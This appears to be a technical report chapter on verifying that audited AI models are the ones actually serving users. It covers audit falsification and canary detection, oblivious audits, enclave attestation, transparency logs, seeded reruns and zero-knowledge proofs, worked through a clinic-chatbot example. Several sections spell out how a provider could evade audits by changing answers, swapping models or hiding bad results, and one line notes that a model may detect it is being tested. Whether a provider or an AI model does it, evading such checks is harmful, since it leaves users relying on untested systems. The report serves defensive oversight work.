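Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many answers a provider must falsify to pass an audit. They consider a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as approving loans, and an auditor who compares approval rates for two groups of applicants. Let *d* be the gap between the two rates and *e* the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. If the smaller group has *n*ₘᵢₙ applicants in the audit, changing one decision moves the gap by at most 1/*n*ₘᵢₙ. A provider that knows the audit questions must therefore change at least

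*m* = (*d* − *e*) × *n*ₘᵢₙ

decisions, rounded up. In the paper's example, the audit covers 400 applicants, 200 from each group, and the gap is one percentage point too large. The provider needs to change only 0.01 × 200 = 2 decisions. If the smaller group had 40 applicants, one change could be enough.

The auditor can try to catch this with hidden check questions, which the paper calls canaries. These are questions for which the auditor already has a trustworthy answer, for example because someone asked them through an ordinary customer account. If the provider changes its answer to one of them, the auditor sees the mismatch. With *n* questions in the audit, *m* changed answers and *k* check questions, the chance of catching the provider is

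1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ,

where *q* is the chance that the provider cannot tell a given check question from the others.

If the provider can't recognise any of the check questions (*q* = 1) and the auditor hides 50 among the 400, the chance of catching a provider that makes two changes is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. With forty changes, it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Check questions are therefore good at exposing large-scale falsification but poor at exposing the two changes that this provider needs. To have a 95% chance of catching those, the auditor would need trustworthy answers to about 310 of the 400 questions. If the provider can recognise nine check questions in ten, the chance of catching forty changes falls to about 39%.

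### Why large models are harder to audit

A provider could also answer honestly throughout the audit and replace the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume that the new model must repeat the old answers to the audited questions, since the auditor might ask them again, but can answer all other questions differently. They asked how unfair such a replacement could be.

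The answer depends on how flexible the model is. If a lender can use only a simple rule based on income, a few hundred decisions reveal roughly where the cut-off lies, and therefore most of the other decisions. A model flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers can keep the audited ones and change all the rest. For such a model, if the auditor has asked about a share *s* of all possible cases in each group, the approval gap could still lie anywhere within a range of width

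2 − 2*s*,

on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. After checking a tenth of all cases, the auditor has narrowed the range only from 2 to 1.8. The width depends on how many cases the auditor checked in each group and not on which ones, so no strategy for choosing questions does better than picking them at random.

The experiments in the 2024 paper used small models that predict, for example, income or exam results from tables of data. Models that were better at fitting arbitrary answers left more room for manipulation. The paper did not test chatbots, but a chatbot provider would not have to train a replacement carefully. It could store the auditor's questions with their October answers and return those answers whenever someone asked the same questions again.

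### What the auditor's private knowledge adds

An auditor often knows something about what the right answers should be. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, examined how much this knowledge helps against a provider that falsifies its answers. They proved that it doesn't help if the provider knows exactly what the auditor will compare the answers with, because the provider can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. Comparing the answers with a public dataset therefore offers no protection against falsification.

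An auditor's private set of questions with known answers can help detect this kind of manipulation. To close an approval gap dishonestly, a provider has to change some decisions, and many of the changed decisions will be wrong. If the system makes more mistakes on the private questions than a good model should, the auditor has reason to be suspicious. The provider can't easily avoid this because it doesn't know which answers the auditor has.

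Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such audits with 100 to 5,000 questions, using models that predicted employment from census data or judged photographs of celebrities. When the models judged whether a person was smiling, the unfairness a provider could hide shrank towards zero as the audit grew. In the other tasks they plotted, the provider could still hide some unfairness in the largest audits. Good models make few mistakes about smiles, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. In tasks where even good models are often wrong, a provider can pass off falsified answers as ordinary mistakes.

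### Hiding the real questions in a larger set

The 2026 paper proposes an *oblivious audit*, in which the provider answers a large set of questions without learning which answers the auditor retrieves. The auditor and the provider first agree on the questions. The provider answers them all and sends the auditor a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the answers without revealing them. The auditor then picks a smaller set of the questions at random and retrieves only those answers.

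The retrieval uses a technique called *private information retrieval*. Suppose the provider has stored five answers and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 and sends them to the provider. The encryption lets the provider do arithmetic on the numbers without reading them. The provider multiplies each number by the corresponding answer and adds up the results, which gives an encrypted copy of the third answer that only the auditor can decrypt. The provider has used all five answers in the same way, so it can't tell which one the auditor wanted. The auditor can also check that the answers are the ones the provider committed to. One retrieval from a database of about a gigabyte took around 0.12 seconds.

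Suppose the loan system's gap is again one percentage point too large, and the auditor secretly draws the 400 applicants from a set of 2,000, half from each group. The provider can bring the overall gap down to the limit by changing 10 of the 2,000 decisions. But the gap among the 400 will vary by chance, so the provider will pass only about half the time.

To pass 95% of the time, the provider has to overcorrect. If approval rates are near one half, a rough calculation gives about 85 changes, and 50 check questions that the provider doesn't recognise would then expose it nearly 90% of the time. The formula from Godinot and colleagues gives 220 changes, which is guaranteed to be enough but is not the minimum.

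They also calculated the effect for models trained on three real datasets, assuming the provider wants to hide half of its gap. The large set was twice the size of the audit. The auditor had 50 check questions, each with an 80% chance of going unnoticed.

| Data and groups compared | Changes needed, ordinary audit | Changes needed, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
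|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of changes roughly quadruples, but the set of questions also doubles, so the share of answers that the provider has to falsify only doubles. The chance of detection depends on that share. In the hate speech data, the smaller group made up 8% of cases and the original gap was below one percentage point, so even the oblivious audit would almost never catch the provider.

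### From yes-or-no decisions to chatbots

The counting argument also applies to any score that one answer can change only by a limited amount, including a chatbot's rate of dangerous answers. If the clinic's chatbot gives one dangerous answer in 1,000, a test of 30,000 questions will produce about 30. The provider can get a clean result by replacing those 30, or 0.1% of the answers. With 50 check questions that the provider doesn't recognise, the auditor would have less than a 5% chance of detecting the replacements, and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

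Some of the defences work less well for safety tests, because cheating on a safety test makes the answers better. A lender that falsifies a fairness audit has to give some applicants the wrong decision, and those errors may expose the fraud. But a provider that falsifies a dosage test replaces wrong doses with right ones, which arouse no suspicion. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found a similar limit in their own setting: an auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation if its reference answers are already perfectly fair. Checking answers against a pharmacist's private list of correct doses therefore can't reveal that the auditor is getting special treatment. The auditor also needs to know what answers ordinary customers receive.

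Even then, a mismatch is weaker evidence for a chatbot than for a loan decision. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the provider can say that the clinic got a bad one and the auditor a good one by chance. To rule that out, the auditor would have to repeat the question many times through both accounts. Giving the auditor a different model is a cruder way to cheat and easier to catch. The wording of most answers will probably change, so the auditor can compare the two accounts using the equality test of Gao and colleagues, even if no one knows the right doses.

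Oblivious audits are also weaker here because the provider knows the whole set of questions. It doesn't know which ones count, but it could run all of them through a better, more expensive system. Doubling the set from 30,000 to 60,000 questions would only double the provider's bill. The two sides also can't list the questions for a long conversation in advance when each one depends on the previous answer.

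A better version for chatbots would use questions that customers have already asked. The provider would commit to each answer when sending it, and the auditor would draw a secret sample from those records. To improve its result, the provider would have to give real customers better answers. The clinic's saved conversations could serve as check questions, because the provider would not know which customers were cooperating with the auditor. The auditor would need a way to protect patients' details, and customers would have to keep their records.

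An auditor testing a chatbot that anyone can buy may not need any of this. It can buy ordinary accounts, or borrow those of several clinics, and spread its questions over a few weeks. This works only as long as the provider cannot tell which questions come from the auditor. A provider that sells only to identified hospitals may be able to tell.

### Reading silence as bad news

Even a provider that chooses what to publish may gain nothing by hiding bad results. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions buyers assume the worst when a seller withholds information.

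Suppose five providers know that their chatbots give 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dangerous answers per 100,000 questions, and none has published its figure. Customers assume that each has the average, which is 5. The providers with 1 and 3 can improve their reputations by publishing, so they do. The average among the remaining providers is now 7, so the provider with 5 publishes too. That raises the average to 8, and the provider with 7 publishes. Only the provider with 9 is left, and customers can work out that its figure must be bad.

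The argument requires customers to know that every provider has the figure. In practice, a silent provider may never have run the test. Suppose half of all providers are compliant, 40% have tested their chatbots, and those with good results always publish. Then 60% of compliant providers and all non-compliant ones are silent, so a silent provider still has about a 38% chance of being compliant, compared with 50% for providers overall. If every provider had run the test, that chance would be zero. A provider that expects a bad result can therefore protect itself by not testing.

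Publishing test results also has to be affordable, safe and believable. Large tests are expensive, and detailed results about dangerous capabilities could help attackers. If a bad provider can produce an impressive report by submitting a special version of its system or hiding failed tests, a good provider gains less from publishing an honest report.

Customers must also notice what is missing and agree on which results are better. Most of the companies on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard publish safety results, but a company that publishes forty test scores can leave out another without most readers noticing. For example, few people would look for a figure on children's doses unless they worked in a clinic.

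The pharmacist can learn more from a provider's silence by first asking a direct question. Before the clinic signs, the pharmacist could ask how many times the provider has measured dosage errors, on which versions, and with what results. Because a provider that has never tested can say so, a refusal to answer gives the pharmacist much better reason to suspect a bad result than a figure missing from the provider's website would. An auditor inside the company can reason the same way about a document it isn't allowed to see.

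## Hardware attestation of the audited model

A provider can rig an audit because it controls the computers that answer the auditor's questions. A *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), removes part of that control. It is a protected area of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it even with full administrator rights. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. If the auditor's test and users' questions both ran inside enclaves, the provider could not prepare special answers for the auditor. The processors could also sign statements showing that the same model was loaded both times.

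### What the chip measures and signs

Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, newer designs protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system that shares a server with others. In *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), Asad, McClurg and Woodhead of Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, describe how this works on AMD's server chips. AMD's design assumes that the cloud company's software, which starts and stops the virtual machines, may be hostile.

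When a virtual machine starts, a small security processor on the chip goes through its initial memory one block, or page, at a time. It adds each page to a running hash:

*d*ᵢ = *H*(*d*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ).

Here *H* is the hash function and *d*ᵢ is the value after page *i*. The final value is called the *measurement*. Changing one byte, moving a page or loading the pages in a different order gives a different measurement.

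The measurement typically covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, its startup settings and the processor's initial state. It leaves out everything the machine loads afterwards, such as files from a disk or code from the internet. This usually includes a model's weights, because they are so large. The chip's measurement therefore identifies the program that loads the model, and that program has to hash the weights itself.

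Software inside the enclave can request a signed report from the chip at any time and add 64 bytes of its own data, which is enough for a hash. The chip signs the measurement, the added bytes and details of its firmware with a key derived from secrets AMD built into the silicon. In this form of remote attestation, the clinic checks the signature against AMD's certificates.

The clinic needs software that checks the attestation report before sending a nurse's question outside the clinic. The software should first check that the signature is valid, but a valid signature is not enough by itself.

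| What the clinic's software checks | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|
| The signature traces back to AMD's root certificate, which the software already holds | Somebody without an AMD chip could sign a fake report |
| AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate, and the firmware is recent enough | A chip with a known flaw could sign the report |
| The measurement matches the expected value | A genuine chip could be running a different program |
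| Debugging is off | The operator might be able to look inside |
| The report contains a random number that the software has just sent | The operator could replay an old report |
| The report contains a hash of the key that encrypts the connection | The clinic could be talking to some other machine |

Someone also has to compute the expected measurement by building the enclave's program from its source code. This works only if every build produces an identical file, since even a different timestamp in the file would change the measurement.

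### From the audit to the answer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a protocol that uses these reports to link an audit to later answers. The first of its three stages is optional.

In the preparation stage, an enclave makes a smaller, quantized copy of the model. Schnabl and colleagues included this stage because some enclaves can't hold a large model. Before the enclave makes the copy, the provider checks the enclave's report, then encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it. The chip signs the hashes of the original and the copy together.

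In the audit stage, the auditor and a regulator first agree on the test questions and the code that runs and grades the test. A new enclave starts, and the provider and the auditor each check its report. The provider then sends the enclave the model and the auditor sends it the test, both encrypted so that the auditor never sees the weights and the provider never sees the questions. The enclave runs the test in a sealed compartment, so that neither side's code can interfere with the record, and produces a single overall score. The chip signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

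When the clinic uses the chatbot, another enclave downloads the audit statement from the log and includes it in its first report. The provider loads the model, and the enclave computes the model's hash. If the hash differs from the one in the audit statement, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, the clinic's software encrypts the nurse's question to the enclave and receives the answer with another signed statement.

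| Stage | What the chip signs together | What the clinic can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Hashes of the full model and the smaller copy | The copy came from that model |
| Audit | Hashes of the tested model and the test, and the score | That model got that score on that test |
| Use | Hash of the answering model, the question, the answer and the score | The audited model gave this answer |

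Suppose the model tested on 1 October has a hash beginning 7c41. In December a nurse asks about paracetamol for a child, and the signed statement with the answer also contains 7c41. If the provider had switched to a cheaper model in November, the enclave would have computed a different hash and shut down, so the nurse would have received no answer rather than one from an untested model. For the model itself, the matching hashes provide the link between evaluation and answer that Abraham and Bucknall found missing at all nine companies they scored.

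The clinic can also keep the signed statements. If an answer turns out to be dangerous, the pharmacist can use them to show a regulator that the audited model gave that answer to that question, which a screenshot could not prove. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use in court after a self-driving car accident, to show that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

Running the audit in an enclave also prevents the provider from giving the auditor's account a stricter filter, replacing a few bad answers or running the questions through a better system. The model could still detect from the wording of the questions that it is being tested.

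The protocol works best when code can do the grading. A program can mark multiple-choice questions inside the enclave, but a pharmacist judging whether a dose is dangerous has to work outside it. The auditor could load a second model into the enclave as the grader and accept its mistakes. Or the enclave could release signed answers for people to grade, but then the clinic has to trust the graders for the final score.

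The preparation stage lets a provider audit the small copy but serve the full model, on the assumption that the copy is a valid approximation. The chip can prove that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the researchers' tests, the small copy of Llama 3.1 8B in the enclave answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly and the full-precision model answered 58.9%, although a shorter context limit explains part of the gap. The clinic should require that the audited and served models have the same hash.

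### What the public log adds

Although a chip's signature stops a provider from inventing a good result, the provider could still hide a bad one. For example, it might have audited the chatbot again in November, received a worse score and shown the clinic only the October statement. A *transparency log* is a record that its operator can only add to, and that anyone entitled to read it can check for tampering.

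*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that such logs typically use a Merkle tree. A computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value remains. Altering or deleting an old entry changes that final value, so anyone who recorded the earlier value can detect the change. Confirming that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries takes about 20 further hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number of values.

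An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs, each internally consistent. It could show the auditor one that includes the November result and show the clinic one that doesn't. It could also show the clinic an old copy of a genuine log. Readers can catch this by comparing the logs' final values with one another or by relying on independent witnesses to compare them. Running the log inside an enclave doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a provider could run two such enclaves. Shiina and colleagues' system, CORDE, therefore makes the enclave that answers questions report which log it writes to, so that the user's software can check that it is reading the same log.

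Abandoned audits need separate treatment because the operator, which controls the power and the network, can stop an enclave in the middle of a test or keep the score from reaching the log. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave publishes a signed report as soon as it starts. If the log kept these reports too, anyone could see when an audit had begun but no score had been logged, and could spot a provider that had run twenty audits and published one score.

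### What enclaves cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service, using its Nitro Enclaves. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summaries of news articles and toxic chat messages. Nitro Enclaves can't use graphics processors (GPUs), which run most language models, so the prototype ran on ordinary processors. For comparison, they also ran the same compressed model on machines without an enclave, and the full-precision version on a GPU.

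| Setup | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary machine with 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary machine with 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The middle rows make it possible to split that figure into two parts:

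5.80 / 0.12 = (5.80 / 2.61) × (2.61 / 0.12) ≈ 2.2 × 21.7 ≈ 48.

The factor of 21.7 comes from running without a GPU and would apply even without an enclave. The factor of 2.2 comes from the enclave, mostly because it needed a machine twice as large. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower. The paper's summary gives 21.7 as the enclave's cost relative to a GPU, but its table shows the full figure is 48.

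Suppose each of the 30,000 answers in the clinic's audit is 100 tokens long. At these prices, the answers would cost $174 in the enclave and $3.60 on the GPU, so either is affordable. Speed is the bigger problem, because one enclave would need 19 days to produce them, compared with about four hours on the GPU. In daily use, a nurse would wait almost a minute for each answer from the enclave.

Newer GPUs can join the protected environment, which removes most of this overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attested evaluation, fine-tuning, quantization and chat sessions using an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU, and measured less than 11% overhead for common operations.

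Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a more recent chip, the B200. They ran each workload on the same server with confidential computing on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Schnabl and colleagues had reported a year earlier that protected GPUs could not work together on one large model, a limit that no longer applied in these tests.

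Results this good required careful setup. With standard software and settings, the loss was between 30% and 40%. Every instruction the processor sends to the GPU must pass through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 millionths of a second. In one test, producing a token took about 181 instructions, and sending them separately made the protected system 2.41 times slower. Bundling them reduced the slowdown to 1.04 times. Workloads with long inputs and short outputs also slowed down more. The clinic's chatbot could be one of them if it reads several pages of a drug reference before writing two lines.

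Even a 40% loss of throughput would raise the cost per answer by only about two thirds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes, and they assumed the system was secure. Both work for Confidential.ai, so an independent replication would be useful. But judging by these figures, cost no longer seems a good reason to leave enclaves out of audits.

### What companies offer

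Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known service of this kind. It handles Apple Intelligence tasks that are too demanding for the user's device, and *OpenPcc* (2026) describes it as the current state of the art. Meta offers a similar service for AI features in WhatsApp, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Google has one called Private AI Compute, but *OpenPcc* notes that outsiders have difficulty verifying Google's promises about it because the company has published neither the source code nor the finished program.

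Cloud companies also rent out the components. Google Cloud sells protected virtual machines with AMD processors and Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and Microsoft Azure offers a service for running AI models confidentially. A chatbot provider that runs an open model could build something like the Attestable Audits protocol from these components.

The companies designed these services mainly to protect customers' data, which requires evidence that the program doesn't store or leak users' questions. Checking a safety claim also requires a signed hash of the model and a published test of that same model, because a provider could change the weights without breaking any privacy promise.

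The largest model providers have been slower to offer attestation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) used documents from four vendors to rate twenty ways of governing AI systems in use. Ansari found that none of the major model APIs studied offered attested inference, though fifteen of the twenty methods already had some commercial technology behind them. These ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates, and that is the company the clinic is trying to check.

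Cohere is one of two companies that have since announced attested services. It added confidential computing to its Model Vault product on 16 September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that the service doesn't log or leak data.

OpenAI announced Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September and began testing it with a small group of customers on 25 November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product processes encrypted questions and answers in "attested confidential environments". It is in alpha and has no published price, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

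Anthropic set out its own plans in June 2025 in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which gives the security of model weights and the privacy of users' data as reasons for the work. The accompanying report by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design but does not provide a system customers can use.

If the clinic's chatbot runs on another company's model, the provider can put its own system prompt and filters in an enclave, but only the model's owner can attest the weights. The clinic may therefore have to wait for the owner even if its provider is willing.

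### What a matching hash leaves open

A measurement is "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it, so a chip will sign an audit statement even if the model did badly or the test was far too easy. In the prototype, the model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the toxic chat prompts, and the enclave could attest that score as easily as a perfect one. The clinic sees only a hash of the secret questions, so it has to trust that the auditor and the regulator included enough questions about children.

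Many parts of a served configuration may also sit outside the enclave. The provider might add its system prompt on an ordinary server, send the combined text to the enclave and filter the answer before returning it. The enclave's statement covers the exact question and answer that it received and gave. If the clinic's software compared these with what the nurse typed and saw, it could detect the changes, but it couldn't tell a useful safety instruction from a harmful one. The provider can solve this by moving the system prompt and filters into the enclave and including them in the measurement, so that the auditor tests them together with the model.

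Routing needs a stricter rule because a provider short of enclaves at busy times could send some questions to an ordinary server and return the answers without a signed statement. The clinic's software would have to reject those answers, so staff would sometimes get no answer.

Other components, such as a drug reference that another company runs, can't easily move inside the enclave. CORDE partly addresses this by logging every piece of user data before it leaves the enclave. In a test of 723 tasks that relied heavily on outside services, this added 0.44% to the average time. The clinic could use such a log to see what the chatbot had asked the drug reference, but not to check whether the reference gave the right dose.

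After any change to the model or to anything else included in the measurement, the measurement no longer matches the audited one. Generating 30,000 new answers for a retest costs a few dollars on a GPU, but experts may need weeks to grade them, which is too long to wait for an urgent fix to a filter. AMD's chips partly solve this by letting the owner of a virtual machine sign the measurement it expects, so users can accept any version signed with a particular key. If the auditor held that key, it could approve a small fix quickly and require a full retest after a large change. The clinic would then depend on the auditor to judge which changes are small.

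If the chatbot's own web page verifies the reports and shows a green tick, the provider controls whether the tick appears. An auditor or an association of hospitals could instead publish the checking software and a list of accepted measurements for all clinics to use. Chantasantitam and colleagues include a trusted authority of this kind in their design. If the enclave's program is secret, that authority needs confidential access to the program's source code, since a clinic can learn very little from a hash of unknown software.

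### Trusting the chip maker

Enclaves reduce the number of companies the clinic has to trust, but make it depend much more on one of them. With AMD's system, the clinic has to assume that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys safe and wrote firmware without serious flaws. In the Attestable Audits prototype, Amazon supplied the enclave technology as well as the cloud service, so the clinic would have to trust one company for both.

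Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware. Suppose two systems each have an independent 2% chance of being secretly broken. A forger would need both to be broken to produce matching false results, and the chance of that is 0.04%. But the provider's weights and the auditor's questions would be on both systems, so the chance of a leak from at least one would rise from 2% to about 4%. A provider might accept that risk for a small model but not for its most valuable one.

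Researchers have broken attestation guarantees on several platforms, sometimes with physical access to the machine and at least once with software alone. A compromised chip may sign a false report that passes every check the clinic's software runs on it.

Chip makers respond to software flaws by issuing new firmware. AMD's signing key changes with the firmware version, and its newer attestation reports list which protections are active. The clinic's software can therefore reject a chip that hasn't received an important fix. The chip maker can also revoke the certificates of affected chips. These measures protect the clinic only after somebody has disclosed the flaw, and only if the clinic keeps its requirements up to date.

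Attacks that need physical access are harder to deal with, because AMD and Intel exclude the most invasive ones from their guarantees and assume that whoever houses the machine will not tamper with the hardware. An ordinary attestation report shows which program is running on a genuine chip but not where the chip is, which could be a guarded data centre or the provider's own workshop.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) proposes adding evidence of the machine's location. Many servers contain a second security chip, called a trusted platform module, that records what the machine loads when it starts. The data centre's operator can certify that this module belongs to one of its machines. The system links the module's signed record to the processor's report and checks that both describe the same virtual machine on the same physical computer. This would prevent a provider from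 running the chatbot in its workshop while presenting evidence from a machine in a data centre. The prototype ran on Google Cloud with Intel processors.

The argument depends on the data centre's operator having no stake in the audit. A cloud company that tampered with its own machines would risk losing customers worth far more than any single chatbot. This is reasonable if the clinic's provider is a small company that rents its servers, but much weaker if the provider owns the data centre, as some of the largest AI companies do, because the company making the safety claim would also certify where the machine is. The clinic could ask such a provider to run the audited model in someone else's data centre, or to let an independent inspector certify the building.

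## Recomputing an answer or proving it cryptographically

A clinic that doesn't want to rely on a chip maker has two other ways to check which model answered a nurse's question. Someone the clinic trusts can rerun the question on a copy of the model, or the provider can send a mathematical proof with the answer. In both cases, the provider should first publish a commitment to the weights, such as a hash, so that it can't later claim to have promised a different model.

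### Why a rerun rarely matches exactly

A checker can run the same question through the same weights and compare the text, but the two texts often differ even when the provider is honest. Computers round numbers after each step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

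The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on its chips, its software and how many other requests it is handling, and a different order can slightly change the result. When two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one input 1,000 times through the model Qwen3-235B with the randomness set to zero and got 80 different outputs.

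### Sharing the random seed

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, a method in which the provider and the verifier use the same random *seed*, a number from which a computer generates a fixed series of random-looking numbers. Many serving programs choose the next token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the *i* with the largest ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ.

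Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *g*ᵢ is the noise and *T* is the temperature. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise exactly. An honest provider's choice can then differ from the verifier's only because of rounding.

Suppose the verifier's copy of the model scores "The" at 4.1 and "Adults" at 3.8, and the seed gives them noise of 0.2 and 0.9. At a temperature of 1 the totals are 4.3 and 4.7, so the answer should begin with "Adults". If the provider's answer begins with "The", there is a gap of 0.4 between its total and the highest one. Rounding might explain a gap of 0.01, but probably not one of 0.4. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from computers known to run the model correctly.

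The verifier can feed the question and the provider's answer through the model together instead of generating the answer again. Processing tokens this way is often three to five times faster than generating them.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished 4-bit copies from the originals with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) within 300 output tokens, the length of three of the clinic's 100-token answers. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect. When the provider compressed only the model's working memory of the conversation to 8 bits, the verifier typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

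The shared seed also makes cheating harder than in tests that only compare the statistics of answers. In one experiment, the researchers adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its answers looked as probable, on average, as the original's. The copy then passed a test based on average probability, but Token-DiFR still detected it.

The method works best when the verifier's chips and software match the provider's. When the verifier had to accept honest answers from several kinds of setup, it could no longer reliably detect when Qwen3-30B-A3B was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Giving more weight to rare large gaps restored much of the lost accuracy.

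The clinic's software should choose the seed for each question, because a provider that chose it could try many seeds and return whichever answer it preferred. If a service doesn't accept a seed, customers can set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, but a dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for those requests.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe a faster check, Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. It detected 4-bit copies of the model from two tokens. But it shows only that the model could have processed the text, so a provider could write any answer and then compute a valid record for it.

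### Who could rerun a closed model

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that customers can't use their methods on a closed model, because the verifier needs the weights. Checking its own traffic could help the provider find faults, but the clinic would still have to trust the provider's report of the result.

An auditor working on the provider's premises or a government testing institute could hold a copy of the model. Cloud companies that serve another developer's closed model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's, are also well placed to rerun it, though they earn money from the model they would be checking. Whoever held the copy would have to protect it from theft, perhaps by keeping it in an enclave. The clinic would also have to send this party its questions and answers, including any patients' details.

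### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the provider show that it computed an answer correctly without revealing the model's weights. The provider first commits to the weights. When a nurse asks a question, the provider runs the model and records the intermediate values. It then constructs a proof that those values follow from the question and the committed weights and lead to the answer. The clinic's software checks the proof using only the commitment, the question and the answer.

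Most of the calculation consists of adding up products of weights and other numbers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main tool for checking such sums, the *sumcheck protocol*. Suppose the provider claims that

2 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 22,

where 2 and 3 are weights. It can write the weights as 2 + *x* and the other numbers as 5 − *x*, so that *x* = 0 gives the first pair and *x* = 1 gives the second. Their product is

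*q*(*x*) = (2 + *x*)(5 − *x*) = 10 + 3*x* − *x*².

The provider sends *q*, and the clinic checks that *q*(0) + *q*(1) = 22. The clinic then picks a random value, for example *x* = 7, and works out *q*(7) = −18. The provider has to show, using its commitments, that the weights give 2 + 7 = 9 and the other numbers give 5 − 7 = −2, and the clinic checks that their product is also −18.

A provider that claimed 23 would have to send a different formula, such as 10 + 4*x* − *x*². This passes the first check, but at *x* = 7 it gives −11. Two different formulas of this type can agree at no more than two values of *x*, so the check will almost certainly catch a false one if *x* is chosen at random from an enormous range.

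A sum of 2ⁿ products takes *n* rounds of this kind, so 4,096 products need only 12. The proof works backwards through the model until it reaches the question. Each layer's check ends in a claim about the layer before, which is checked next. For steps that aren't simple sums, the provider shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table. A full system also adds random masking to hide the weights. The provider usually derives the random challenges by hashing the messages so far, which lets the clinic check the finished proof at any time.

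These methods work with whole numbers, while most models run on rounded decimals. The provider therefore has to convert the model to an exact whole-number version and serve that. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B and found that the converted and ordinary versions had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. The October audit would have to test the converted model, because the proof doesn't cover the original.

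### What proofs cost

Proving takes much longer than answering because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured an earlier system, zkGPT, on the small language model GPT-2. zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token calculation that ran in 0.095 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. The researchers cut the proving time by a factor of up to 6.84 by splitting the proof into parts and working on them in parallel.

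In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) ran a system called zkLLM on a larger model, Llama-2-7B. Generating the proof took 388.3 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds on a machine with a consumer graphics card.

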